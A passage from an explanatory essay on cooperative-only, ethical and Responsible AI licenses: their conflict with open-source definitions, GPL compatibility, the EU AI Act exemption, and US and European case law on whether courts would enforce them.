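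Organizational conditions fail criterion 5. For example, the Anti-Capitalist license excludes most companies, and Mistral's license for Devstral 2 excludes companies with high revenue. Use restrictions, such as the ban on medical advice in BigScience's license, fail criterion 6. The Peer Production License fails both because it restricts commercial use in general and excludes privately owned firms that employ wage earners. Version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License mostly fails criterion 5, although it looks like a use restriction, because a licensee that mistreats its workers may not use the software for anything.

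Few drafters dispute that their licenses fall outside the open-source definition. The Organization for Ethical Source and BigCode both acknowledge this. Open Source Initiative's *User beware* points out that the Commons Clause's own FAQ describes the result of adding the clause, which forbids selling the software, as non-free.

### An approved license for nonprofits

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has approved a license with an organizational condition, but the condition applies to the licensor, and anyone can be a licensee. The *Non-Profit Open Software License version 3.0* (2007) requires the licensor to declare that it is a nonprofit and "derives no revenue whatsoever" from distributing or supporting the software. The lawyer Lawrence Rosen submitted the license in August 2007, and the OSI approved it a month later.

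Rosen based the license on the ordinary Open Software License, which makes licensors vouch that they have the right to license the code. The nonprofit version drops this warranty and also excludes liability for direct damages, so a charity that gives a program away takes on less legal risk.

If a university club publishes a program under this license, a bank can use it, change it and sell copies. But the bank cannot declare that it is a nonprofit, so it has to distribute its copies under the ordinary license and vouch for the code. Another club that passes the program on for free does not have to do either. The license therefore treats organizations differently when they redistribute the program, although all of them have the same right to use, change and share it.

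A drafter who wants to favor cooperatives could similarly try giving them lighter duties instead of excluding everyone else. It is less clear whether the OSI would accept a duty that applies only to large companies, such as Moonshot's requirement that they display the name "Kimi K2".

### Should a license be able to exclude anyone?

The best-known practical argument against use restrictions is that they would be hard to keep track of if many authors added their own. The GNU Project's *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* gives the example of one program that may process any vegetable except spinach and another that may process only spinach. Before each task, users would have to check the licenses of hundreds of components. The GNU Project expects most would give up and use proprietary systems.

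A rough calculation supports the first part. If a system has 300 components, and each has an independent 1% chance of carrying a restriction that affects a particular user, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If all 300 components carried the same restriction, the chance would be only 1%. The argument is therefore strong when each author writes their own list of restrictions, but much weaker when authors share one. McDuff and colleagues hoped to achieve this sharing with standard clauses for AI models, but it is difficult to get authors to agree on a list.

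The prediction about proprietary systems is less convincing, because their licenses contain restrictions too. A commenter on Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* recalled that, for years, Java's license ruled out safety-critical applications. Java still became one of the most widely used programming languages.

Perens objected to the Hippocratic License soon after it appeared in 2019, arguing that it broke the Open Source Definition, which he had drafted, and could not work. Ehmke defended the license on the OSI's mailing list in early 2020, in a message that Weimer (2020) quotes and answers in *Ethical open source licensing*. Ehmke argued that the license did not discriminate against any group or field, but only provided that the software "may not be used in the commission of human rights violations". Ehmke also denied that this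 standard was a matter of opinion, because representatives of the world's nations had agreed on it.

Ehmke's first point is somewhat persuasive if "field of endeavor" means a profession or an industry. Torture is not a field like genetics, and the license would still have let a prison use the software to order food. But the argument relied on the early versions of the license. Some optional modules in version 3.0, such as the one on fossil fuels, clearly exclude whole fields.

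Florian Weimer, a programmer, agreed that the rights themselves were fairly clear and that the issue was not partisan. He replied that people disagreed about who can violate human rights, whether people can waive them, and how to balance one right against another. A newspaper that publishes leaked medical records might be exercising freedom of expression and violating somebody's privacy at the same time. The Universal Declaration does not settle which right should prevail, so the newspaper could not tell whether it was complying with a license that relies on the Declaration.

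Weimer also expected the Hippocratic License to change little in practice. He thought companies that break copyleft licenses usually either comply formally, for example by publishing code they have barely changed, or stop using the program. He expected violators of the Hippocratic License to stop using the software too, rather than change how they treat people.

### The FSF's statement on Responsible AI Licenses

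In April 2026, the FSF extended its objection to cover Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs). Its summary, reproduced in *RAIL* (wxie, 2026), describes any license that denies users their freedom, including RAILs, as "by definition nonfree and unethical". RAILs are nonfree under the FSF's definition, which requires the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The claim that they are unethical needs further argument, and the FSF gave several.

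One of its arguments, as Slashdot quotes it, is that RAILs do not require developers to release what users need to control their own computing, such as the training data, the training settings and the source code. This is true, but permissive licenses do not require it either, so Google can release Gemma 4's weights under the Apache license without publishing the training data. The objection is to releasing weights alone, and removing a RAIL's list of forbidden uses would not answer it.

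The FSF also argued that restrictions can keep people from using a program "for the common good". BigScience's blanket ban on medical advice supports this argument, which is much weaker against a ban on exploiting children.

As alternatives, the FSF proposed government and community support for free software, strong copyleft, and assigning copyrights to organizations that can afford to enforce them. These measures would help people who use software but do little for someone tracked by a government agency using free software, because the agency has all four freedoms and that person is not a user.

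Several Slashdot commenters replied that the FSF restricts people too. The GPL imposes many obligations, and version 3 stops manufacturers of consumer devices from locking out modified software.

The FSF can answer that copyleft never forbids a purpose. A weapons manufacturer and a hospital can both run a GPL program, and if either distributes a modified version, it must give recipients the same freedoms it had. Copyleft restricts distributors to protect the next user, whereas a ban on surveillance restricts users to protect other people. Pointing to copyleft therefore shows that the FSF accepts restrictions in principle, but not that it has to accept this kind. The disagreement over whether a license should also protect people who never receive the software is moral, and appealing to "freedom" does not settle it.

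CoopCycle also disagrees with the definitions, but because it values openness as a way for cooperatives to build and keep shared resources. The AGPL alone would not fully protect those resources from competitors. A delivery company that modified the software would have to offer the source to people who use its service, but one that ran it unchanged would have no obligations to CoopCycle and could undercut its members by paying riders less. But excluding such companies means losing any improvements they might have contributed, which matters for a project with so few contributors.

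These arguments are unlikely to change the FSF's definition soon. In a January 2025 statement quoted in Slashdot's *Why the FSF is Structured the Way It Is*, the FSF named licenses against harmful uses as a recent source of disagreement. It explained that it prevents its members from changing its goals because otherwise a company could change them by paying thousands of people to join.

### Why the code does not combine

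Whether people can legally combine code depends on what each license requires, and the dispute over definitions has no direct effect on that. The GPL allows someone to distribute a program that contains GPL code only if the whole program is under the GPL, and it forbids "any further restrictions" on recipients' rights.

If a courier cooperative adds a route planner licensed under version 3 of the GPL to CoopCycle's software, it needs permission from both copyright owners to give the result to other cooperatives.

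1. The GPL requires the combined program to be free for everyone, including Uber.
2. Coopyleft requires the limits on commercial use in its article 3 to apply.
3. No license for the combined program can satisfy both, so the cooperative may not distribute it.

The cooperative can still combine the two programs for its own private use, because the GPL's conditions take effect when someone distributes the program. If the route planner were under the AGPL, the conflict could arise as soon as the cooperative let customers use the modified program over the internet, even if it never distributed the program.

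One way around the problem is to run the route planner as a separate program that exchanges data with CoopCycle's software, as long as the two do not form a single work. The route planner's owner can also grant an exception, although a project with many contributors may need the consent of all of them. Code under the MIT license can be included in Coopyleft software because the MIT license lets people add their own terms. But if an MIT project includes Coopyleft code, the limits on commercial use still apply to that code.

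CoopCycle lost access to a large amount of code by adding article 3. According to the GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL*, the AGPL and version 3 of the GPL let programmers link modules under the two licenses in one program. Software under the plain AGPL could have included the route planner.

Licenses that restrict use create the same conflict. For example, a volunteer whose map viewer includes both React-leaflet, which is under the Hippocratic License, and someone else's GPL code cannot lawfully distribute it without an exception. Cooperative-only licenses can also conflict with each other. Coopyleft and the Peer Production License each require adaptations to stay under their own terms, so even a worker cooperative that qualifies under both may be unable to publish a work that combines material under the two licenses.

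AI models cause fewer conflicts of this kind. A GPL program that loads a model's weights as a data file probably does not form a single work with them, so people can usually run a RAIL-licensed model with open-source software.

### Adding a restriction to the AGPL

Instead of writing a new license, a licensor could attach a sentence such as "for worker cooperatives only" to the AGPL. Section 7 of the AGPL lets licensors add permissions freely, but allows only six kinds of added requirements. These concern warranties, notices and credits, misrepresentation of origin, the use of names in publicity, trademarks, and indemnities. None of them depends on who the recipient is or what the recipient does with the program. Any other added requirement is a "further restriction", and a recipient "may remove that term".

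The removal right was a response to companies that included the full GPL with a program but added a second file prohibiting commercial redistribution. Bradley Kühn, who has worked on copyleft since the late 1990s, describes this practice in Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026). Under version 2 of the GPL, users who noticed the contradiction had to follow the stricter term. The practice was widespread by the time the FSF was drafting version 3, around 2006.

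Neo4j, a database company, did the same with the AGPL. It had offered its Enterprise Edition under either a paid license or the AGPL. It then added the Commons Clause to the AGPL's full text and called the result the Neo4j Sweden Software License. John Mark Suhy, whose company PureThink had been a Neo4j reseller until 2017, replaced this license with the plain AGPL. The Graph Foundation, which Suhy had helped found, released the software as ONgDB and described it as free and open source.

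Neo4j sued, and in May 2021 a federal court in California ruled that this description was false advertising because Suhy had no right to remove the clause. The court reasoned that "you" in the AGPL means the licensee, so section 10's ban on imposing further restrictions applies only to licensees, and a copyright owner can license its own work on any terms.

That explains section 10 but not section 7, whose removal right also belongs to "you" and covers any further restriction in the program as received, whoever added it. The OSI cites a drafting note from the GPL's revision in which the FSF was "particularly concerned" about authors who add terms such as a ban on commercial use to their own programs. Neo4j's best argument is probably that a company that adds a restriction obviously intends it to apply, and a court might give that intention more weight than standard text. The Software Freedom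 Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, answers that Neo4j chose the whole AGPL and should be held to its own drafting.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the ruling in March 2022. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) welcomed the part about advertising in *Court affirms it's false advertising to claim software is Open Source*, but noted that the description would have been true if Suhy had been allowed to remove the clause. Mitchell (2022) noted that the decision was unpublished and not precedent, and that neither court had mentioned the OSI or its approval of licenses. The appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Bad Early Court Decision for AGPLv3 Has Not Yet Been Appealed*.

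The trial judge nevertheless considered the question settled for this lawsuit. In *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2023), the judge excluded an expert report in which Kühn argued that the drafters had designed the removal right for exactly this situation. The same order granted Neo4j judgment on its claim that the defendants had unlawfully removed copyright information.

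The defendants appealed again. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7* (2025) warns that the trial court's reading could affect every license in the GPL family, because they all contain the same language. The Free Software Foundation announced a brief in March 2025, while the appeal was pending. In April 2026, *The Logo Trap* (Westerik, 2026) still described the law on such additions as unsettled.

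### Keeping a logo that nobody may use

The Dutch lawyer Maurits Westerik was writing about a newer dispute over OnlyOffice, a Latvian company's office suite that has been under the AGPL since 2016. In 2021 its owner added one term that requires distributors to keep the original logo and another that denies them any rights to the company's trademarks. Section 7 of the AGPL allows requirements about credits and trademarks, so each term looks permissible on its own. Together, they require distributors to display a logo they have no permission to use.

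In March 2026 Nextcloud and other European companies launched Euro-Office, a modified version of OnlyOffice without the added terms. OnlyOffice called this a violation and argued that its license was indivisible. Nextcloud's *Euro-Office* replies that the combination of terms was a further restriction, which any recipient may remove. Westerik agrees, partly because section 7 allows only "reasonable" notices, and it is hard to call a requirement reasonable if people can meet it only by infringing a trademark.

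The FSF responded with an article arguing that a company cannot market software as AGPL-licensed while adding terms that reduce the rights the AGPL guarantees, according to Borisov's *Free Software Foundation Says OnlyOffice Cannot Use AGPL to Restrict Forks*. ONLYOFFICE's *Open Letter to the Euro-Office Team* (2026) says the company had asked the FSF on April 6 to clarify parts of the license and had received no answer by April 21.

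Like Neo4j, licensors who want to favor cooperatives benefit if courts enforce restrictions added to the AGPL. If the trial court was right, a licensor can limit a program to worker cooperatives by adding a sentence to the AGPL. If the FSF is right, a company such as Uber could delete that sentence and use the program under the unmodified AGPL.

CoopCycle took a safer approach by rewriting the AGPL as a separate license with its own name. Article 3 is part of Coopyleft rather than an addition to it, so it would be difficult to remove under the right to remove additions, even if the text keeps that right. The FSF allows people to reuse its license terms if they change the name and leave out the preamble, and may object if they don't. In a November 2023 statement about the Commons Clause, quoted in Slashdot's *The FSF Condemns Unauthorized Derivatives of GNU Licenses*, the FSF pointed out that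 it owns copyrights and trademarks in the GNU licenses.

A licensor could also license a program to everyone under the unchanged AGPL and give cooperatives an extra permission, for example to keep their modifications private. The program would remain open source and compatible with GPL code. But cooperatives would gain only a small advantage, because companies could still use the program, and section 7 of the AGPL lets anyone who passes on a copy remove the extra permission from that copy.

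### Distributions and company policies

Debian includes only programs that meet its guidelines, though it can carry other software in a separate "non-free" section that is not officially part of the distribution. A program in the main section may not depend on one outside it, so a restrictive license on a small library can keep out every program that needs the library. The JSON License had this kind of effect around 2013, when Debian and Fedora, another Linux distribution, replaced a component of the programming language PHP because it contained code under that license.

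This matters more for libraries than for a complete service. A courier cooperative gets its software from CoopCycle and is unlikely to look for it in Debian, but someone who writes a small library usually hopes other people's programs will include it.

Many companies let their programmers use code under familiar open-source licenses without asking a lawyer each time. The OSI warns that any combination of terms it has not approved "requires professional advice", which removes much of this convenience. The burden is greatest for a small firm without lawyers, even if it qualifies for the license. Companies may also reject licenses that the OSI has approved. Google bans AGPL code internally, so it would probably avoid CoopCycle's software even without article 3.

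### The AI Act's exemption

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or give documentation to businesses that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. All of these providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemptions do not apply to models that the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

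To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a license that allows access, use, modification and distribution. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 list restrictions that disqualify a license:

- limiting the model to noncommercial use or research
- prohibiting distribution
- restricting use once a company has a certain number of users
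- requiring a separate commercial license for particular uses

Llama 4's limit of 700 million users falls directly under the third item. Mistral's limit for Devstral 2 is based on revenue, but it requires large companies to obtain a commercial license, so it would probably disqualify the model too. A license that allowed only worker cooperatives to use a model commercially would very likely disqualify that model for similar reasons.

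The Commission tolerates more use restrictions than the OSI or the FSF does. Its guidelines allow limited safety-related terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A narrow ban on using a model to develop weapons could therefore be compatible with the exemption, although it would fail criterion 6.

BigScience's license is harder to classify because its use restrictions are so varied. The ban on producing information for asylum decisions plausibly protects fundamental rights, and the ban on medical advice might count as a safety measure. The ban on disparaging people is hard to justify on either ground, and it could disqualify a provider from the exemption even if the other restrictions are acceptable. A provider that wants both the exemption and some use restrictions would do better to restrict only a few seriously dangerous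 uses than to adopt BigScience's full list.

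## Would a court enforce these restrictions?

No court is known to have ruled on a cooperative-only license, the Hippocratic License or a RAIL. The Neo4j lawsuit came fairly close, since it concerned a ban on selling software, but its outcome depended on advertising and on whether a recipient could delete the ban. The most useful precedents, which involve model trains, a video game and photocopied math lessons, settle some general rules, mainly for the United States. How those rules apply to restrictions such as "worker-owned" or "no surveillance" has to be inferred.

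### Is there a protected work?

A licensor has to own a copyright to sue for infringement. It is settled law that copyright covers software. A U.S. appeals court held in 1983 that it protects both source code and object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer runs and people cannot read.

Enforcement is less certain for model weights. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that U.S. copyright probably does not cover them. One reason is that copyright requires a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office won't register what a machine produces without human creative control, and it compares prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar, because developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets billions of numbers and nobody chooses their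 individual values. The other reason is that copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation, and a model's weights are in effect the procedure for turning an input into an output.

Copying object code is infringement even though object code, like model weights, is functional and unreadable. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights differ because, unlike object code, they are not a translation of anything a person wrote.

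A developer could instead claim copyright in something related to the weights, such as the selection of training data. But U.S. law protects a selection only if it is creative, and scraping whatever is available online is not. The code that comes with a model is probably copyrighted, but it is short, and users can run the same weights with other software. A developer could also train a model to memorize a text the developer owns and then argue that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. AI companies are unlikely to want to make this argument, because it would help the authors who are suing them for storing copyrighted books in their models.

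All this is a prediction by two scholars, mainly about the United States. Britain's 1988 copyright act, for example, gave the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the arrangements for creating it. The argument also does not extend to training data that people made themselves. The isiXhosa speech recordings in the Esethu project normally have their own protection, so the license on them has a firmer basis than a license on a model trained with them.

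If Henderson and Lemley are right, a licensor of model weights can rely only on contract law. A restriction such as "for worker cooperatives only" might then bind someone who copies a program but not someone who copies a model without agreeing to the terms.

### Is the term a condition or a covenant?

A license condition limits the permission itself, so a licensee who breaks it is copying without permission and infringes the copyright. A covenant is only a promise, and breaking it is a breach of contract.

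The leading case on public licenses is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that wrote DecoderPro, a free program for configuring the chips in model locomotives. Matthew Katzer's company sold a rival product that contained DecoderPro files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of the company's changes. The trial court thought Jacobsen had only a contract claim, because the license let people modify the software so freely.

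The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit disagreed in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Hochberg's opinion gave weight to the wording of the license, which described its terms as "the conditions under which a Package may be copied" and granted rights "provided that" users did certain things. In California contract law, "provided that" usually marks a condition.

Katzer also argued that someone who gives software away has no economic interest for copyright to protect. The court answered that free licenses can bring authors a reputation and improvements from strangers, and that the missing notices would have led users back to Jacobsen's project. Stanford CIS (2008), a law school center whose lawyers had represented Creative Commons in the case, welcomed the court's recognition that a licensor's economic interests are not always about money. This reasoning applies less clearly to a cooperative-only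 clause, which mostly benefits other cooperatives rather than the author.

Calling a restriction a condition does not always make violating it copyright infringement. MDY Industries sold a bot that played *World of Warcraft* while its owner was away, although the game's terms of use banned bots. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that players who used the bot broke a covenant but did not infringe. As Henderson and Lemley summarize the rule, the condition must be connected to the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. The ban on bots lacked that connection because players copied the game into their computers' memory in the same way with or without a bot. The judges worried that software companies could otherwise turn any behavior they disliked into infringement by calling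 it a condition. They suggested that failure to pay might be an exception.

The table applies both cases to the licenses in question. The results are inferences, and they assume that each license calls its terms conditions.

| What the defendant does | Probable claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An investor-owned company copies a program licensed only to worker cooperatives | Infringement | It never had permission, and copying is an exclusive right |
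| A cooperative qualifies, later sells shares to outside investors, and keeps running the program | Unclear | Selling shares copies nothing, but the cooperative may need continuing permission to run the program |
| A licensee runs an unmodified program for surveillance | Probably breach of contract only | Like the ban on bots, the term restricts conduct during use |
| A licensee adapts the program for surveillance and distributes the result | Probably infringement | Adapting and distributing are exclusive rights |
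| A company underpays its staff while using a program under Hippocratic License 3.0 | Probably breach of contract only | Pay has no connection with copying the program |

The third result could change if the licensee installed the program to spy on people. Installing a program copies it, and the licensor could argue that the license didn't cover copies made for that purpose.

The explanation that comes with *The Anti-Capitalist Software License* says copyright is easier to apply to how people use a work than to who they are. Copyright law does mostly list acts, and it rarely addresses who owns the organization using a work. But copyright owners have always chosen whom to license. A playwright can let one theater perform a play and refuse another because of who owns the theater, without showing that ownership affects the performance. A public license makes the same kind of choice by description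 instead of by name. The explanation therefore seems too pessimistic about enforcement against companies that never qualified for the license. It is more convincing about a cooperative that qualified and later changed its organizational form, because copyright law doesn't regulate that change.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *MDY* binds only the federal courts in its region, so courts elsewhere might not follow it. The Federal Circuit's decision in *Jacobsen* didn't set a national rule either, because the court was applying Ninth Circuit and California law.

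### Is the term clear enough?

The lawyer Kate Downing wrote that vagueness would probably make some of the use restrictions in RAILs unenforceable. Mitchell replied in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* that contract law has no such rule. Judges strike down vague criminal laws, but the state imposes those on people who never agreed to them. Property law requires precise deeds because later buyers have to know where the land ends, long after the original parties have died. Neither reason applies to an agreement between a licensor and a licensee.

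When a contract term is unclear, a court usually interprets it. The court looks at dictionaries and the context, and as a last resort it can read the words against the party that wrote them. If an important term is so unclear that the parties may never have reached a deal, the court can instead declare the whole agreement void for indefiniteness. This is rare, and it would not help a licensee, who would be left with no license.

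Mitchell seems right about the law, but a licensor can still lose when a court interprets an unclear term. In 2014, two courts in Cologne ruled on the public broadcaster Deutschlandradio's use of a photograph on its website under a Creative Commons license for noncommercial use. The lower court took "noncommercial" to mean purely private and ruled against the broadcaster. The appeals court found that the term had no single clear meaning, resolved the doubt against the licensor, and accepted the use as noncommercial. (The photographer still won because the broadcaster had cropped out the credit.) A nonprofit hospital that charges its patients could make a similar argument under the Peer Production License, at least in Germany.

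U.S. courts can reach a similar result through the burden of proof. When both sides agree that there is a license but disagree about what it covers, the copyright owner generally has to prove that the copying went beyond it. "Worker-owned" clearly excludes a company whose shares all belong to a pension fund, and BigScience's ban on disparaging others clearly covers a smear campaign. The licensor would have more trouble proving that a cooperative with one trainee is not worker-owned, or that a theater critic's reviews violate the ban.

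Vague terms can still discourage people. Mitchell compares them to weapons with "splash damage", because cautious companies also avoid uses that the terms might not prohibit. IBM, for example, asked Crockford for permission instead of assuming that a ban on evil was meaningless. Companies also write very broad rules into their own terms of service so that they have something to cite when they remove a customer. This is evidence of how companies with lawyers behave, but weaker evidence of how a judge would treat a company that ignored the term.

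### Who counts as the licensee?

An organization that qualifies for a license often pays someone else to do part of its work. Great Minds, a nonprofit publisher, let schools copy its math lessons under a Creative Commons license that allowed only noncommercial use. School districts paid FedEx Office to print the lessons, and Great Minds sued FedEx for making money from the copies.

The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, ruled for FedEx in *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018), holding that the company needed no license of its own to make copies for schools. The schools were the licensees, and nothing in the license required them to make the copies themselves. A teacher could have made them, and FedEx was doing the same job at the schools' direction. The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in 2019 in a case against Office Depot, although that company had actively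 sought the schools' business.

By the same reasoning, a worker cooperative could probably pay an ordinary hosting company to run a program under the Anti-Capitalist license. The hosting company would not have to be worker-owned, but it could not use the copy to schedule its own staff or offer it to other customers. The Peer Production License may not allow this arrangement. The Second Circuit left licensors free to rule out such help expressly, and section 4(d) forbids any use by a private business that profits from wage labor. If section 4(d) is read as ruling it out, a worker-owned publisher could not hire an ordinary print shop to print its books.

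The outcome is harder to predict when the customer is the one that doesn't qualify. Suppose a bank hires a worker cooperative to run the scheduling program. If the cooperative follows the bank's instructions as its agent, the bank is the user, and it has no permission. If the cooperative decides how to do the job and sells the bank a finished schedule, it has a good argument that it is using its own rights. The Cooperative Software License has a rule against proxies for this situation, but the Anti-Capitalist license doesn't, so a court would have to look at who controlled the work.

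Use restrictions avoid most of this. A contractor that spies on people for a licensee is making the forbidden use, whoever owns either company.

### Who can sue, and for what?

A copyright owner can ask for an injunction, an order to stop using or distributing the work, which the Organization for Ethical Source describes as the main remedy for a licensor. Injunctions are not automatic, and to get a preliminary one, before the case is decided, the owner has to show irreparable harm. When Jacobsen appealed, courts in the Ninth Circuit presumed that infringement caused such harm, but the Ninth Circuit has since dropped that presumption. When the case went back to the trial judge, the judge found no evidence of irreparable harm and denied Jacobsen a preliminary injunction. The parties settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 and stop using the files.

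Damages are difficult to calculate when the software is free. An owner can claim lost income or the infringer's profits, but a volunteer has usually lost no sales, and it is hard to tell how much of a company's profit came from one small library. Under U.S. law, the owner can instead claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For most works, these are available only if the owner registered the copyright before the infringement began, which few volunteers do.

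A licensor who sells exceptions can more easily show what a violation cost it. Artifex, which offers its Ghostscript software under either the GPL or a paid license, sued the South Korean company Hancom for breaking the GPL. In 2017 a California court let the case proceed and accepted that the price of the paid license could help measure the loss. A project that is free for cooperatives and costs other companies $5,000 a year would have a similar starting point for calculating damages. Without a paid version, damages may be close to nothing. In the Deutschlandradio case, the appeals court valued noncommercial use of the photograph at zero because anyone could have had it for free.

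To sue for breach of contract, the owner must show that the user agreed to the license. According to Henderson and Lemley, most U.S. courts enforce online terms if users had to click to accept them, but not if the terms were merely posted somewhere on the site. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to agree to its license, but the same weights are often available elsewhere without that step, sometimes with the license changed or missing. A text file in a code repository is also easy to overlook. This matters less for software, because someone who never read the file has no permission to copy the program, and the owner can sue for copyright infringement.

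These problems combine in RAILs. If the software company in the earlier example leaves BigScience's ban on medical advice out of its contract with the pharmacy, BigScience probably needs a copyright claim to stop the pharmacy, and it has one only if the weights are copyrightable. If they aren't, BigCode's later wording doesn't help, because a condition of permission has no effect when nobody needs permission.

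Mitchell reports that Downing also noticed these gaps and outlined two structures that could close them. In general, a drafter could have the original developer license every later user directly, as the GPL does, or could require each distributor to enforce the terms against its customers. Direct licensing lets the developer sue but still requires either copyright or each user's agreement. Under the other structure, distributors would have to sue their paying customers.

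### Can someone else enforce the license?

A lawsuit against Vizio is testing whether people who didn't write the software can also sue. Software Freedom Conservancy bought a Vizio television that runs on Linux, found GPL software in it and asked for the source code. It sued in California in October 2021 as a customer, not as an author of the software. It claims that buyers are third-party beneficiaries of the GPL, meaning that the contract between Vizio and the programmers exists partly for buyers' benefit. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Current Status of Vizio Case* stresses that the organization wants a court order requiring Vizio to hand over the code, not money.

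Vizio first tried to move the lawsuit to federal court, arguing that the GPL is only a copyright license. A federal judge rejected this argument in May 2022 (LWN, *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts*, 2022). In December 2023 the state court also declined to end the case early.

The Conservancy then lost on a narrower issue. In December 2025, the Orange County Superior Court granted Vizio's motion in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), ruling that version 2 of the GPL does not oblige manufacturers to let people reinstall modified software on their devices. The Conservancy says it never claimed that devices must keep working after such changes.

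The main question is still open. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026) reports that the judge left it for a jury in February 2026 because the evidence about what the license was meant to do is disputed. The jury will also consider a simpler argument. A menu on the television offered the source code on request, and the Software Freedom Conservancy says one of its employees accepted the offer through customer support. In June, Torque News gave the trial dates as August 10–19, 2026, but the Conservancy now lists the trial for "late 2026" and the case as ongoing.

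A victory for the Conservancy would encourage victims who want to sue under version 3.0 of the Hippocratic License. They would have an advantage over the Conservancy because their license expressly gives them a right to sue, while the Conservancy has to infer one from the GPL. But they would still have to prove that the licensee had entered into a contract, and one trial court's verdict would not bind other judges.

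### Does federal copyright law override the contract?

A licensor who has to rely on contract law also faces the risk of preemption in the United States. Federal copyright law preempts (overrides) state-law claims, including contract claims, that duplicate copyright or interfere with it. Henderson and Lemley consider this a serious threat to AI licenses, since a developer that has no copyright in its weights would be using a contract to create something similar. Preemption can apply even when copyright doesn't protect the material.

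Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In 1996 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* that a contract is almost never equivalent to copyright, because it binds only those who agree to it. Many courts follow that decision. The Second Circuit is stricter. In 2022 it rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached its terms of use by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that copyright law overrode the terms because they tried to control copying.

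In 2024, a California judge went further in a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold public posts. Judge Alsup distinguished a negotiated contract between two businesses from "a massive regime of adhesive terms" that a company imposes on hundreds of millions of people. He held that X was trying to set up a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress created. Public licenses are also standard terms that nobody negotiates, so his reasoning could apply to them.

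Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest to enforce, because they come closest to controlling copying. Restrictions on harmful uses have better prospects. A rule against impersonating real people, for example, protects privacy, which a judge could treat as separate from copyright. Courts also tend to uphold requirements to pay, which may help Mistral's revenue limit for Devstral 2, since companies above the limit can buy a license.

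They do not discuss cooperative-only terms, but their argument suggests that these would be hard to enforce, because a rule that only worker cooperatives may copy a set of weights restricts who may copy. This is roughly the opposite of the result for software. If there is a copyright, an organizational condition is easier to enforce than a ban on surveillance, because the copyright owner can choose its licensees. Without a copyright, the ban is more likely to be enforceable, because it restricts something other than copying.

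The *Vizio* case favors licensors on preemption. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that the state court found no preemption of the Conservancy's contract claim. However, that claim is about a promise to hand over source code, which copyright law does not require. A promise not to copy would be more vulnerable to preemption.

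### Misuse and competition law

A court may refuse to enforce a copyright when the owner uses it to control something the copyright does not cover. The first major case was *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990). Lasercomb's standard license forbade customers to develop competing software for 99 years. The court refused to enforce Lasercomb's copyright, even against defendants who had copied its program without ever agreeing to that clause.

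Cooperative-only licenses look fairly safe from this defense because an ordinary courier company that cannot use CoopCycle's code can still write its own. The Hippocratic License 3.0 is more exposed because it uses the copyright in what may be a very small library to regulate wages and supply chains. But a defendant would have to convince a judge that requiring a company to pay its workers equally is against public policy. Downing also mentioned misuse as a possible objection to RAILs, though Mitchell thought it was safe to assume that misuse would not defeat them.

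Competition law is mostly a problem for licensors with market power. Businesses can generally choose whom they deal with, though Henderson and Lemley point out that courts are more suspicious when a company deals only with those who promise not to compete. Competitors who jointly exclude a rival also risk violating it. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a purchasing cooperative of office-supply stores did not automatically break the law by expelling a member, unless it had market power or control over something stores needed to compete. CoopCycle has neither, since the large delivery platforms have their own software. A federation whose program became essential for every courier in a city would have to be more careful.

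### Suing a government

Many use restrictions target police forces, armies and immigration agencies, which are harder to sue than companies. Hacktivismo's clause waiving a government's immunity is unlikely to work against the U.S. government, because only Congress can waive federal immunity, so an official can't waive it by installing a program.

Congress lets copyright owners claim money from the federal government, but not obtain an injunction. The same rule protects contractors who copy a work for the government with its authorization or consent. A programmer whose library ends up in a contractor's system for ICE might therefore get paid for the infringement but could not stop it. The German company Bitmanagement, for instance, showed that the U.S. Navy had installed its 3D software without meeting a condition about tracking the number of users. In 2022 a court awarded it $154,400.

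State governments have even stronger protection. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that Congress had not validly removed their immunity from copyright lawsuits, so a state police department that broke a surveillance ban would probably not have to pay damages unless the state agreed to the suit. Hacktivismo's clause has a better chance against foreign governments because they can waive immunity in a contract, but a court might still ask whether the employee who downloaded the program had authority to waive it.

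### Europe

In the best-known French case, the licensor is a worker cooperative, Entr'Ouvert. It publishes Lasso, a library for logging in to websites, under either the GPL or a paid license. The telephone company Orange used Lasso in a portal for the French state, and Entr'Ouvert sued Orange in 2011 for violating the GPL.

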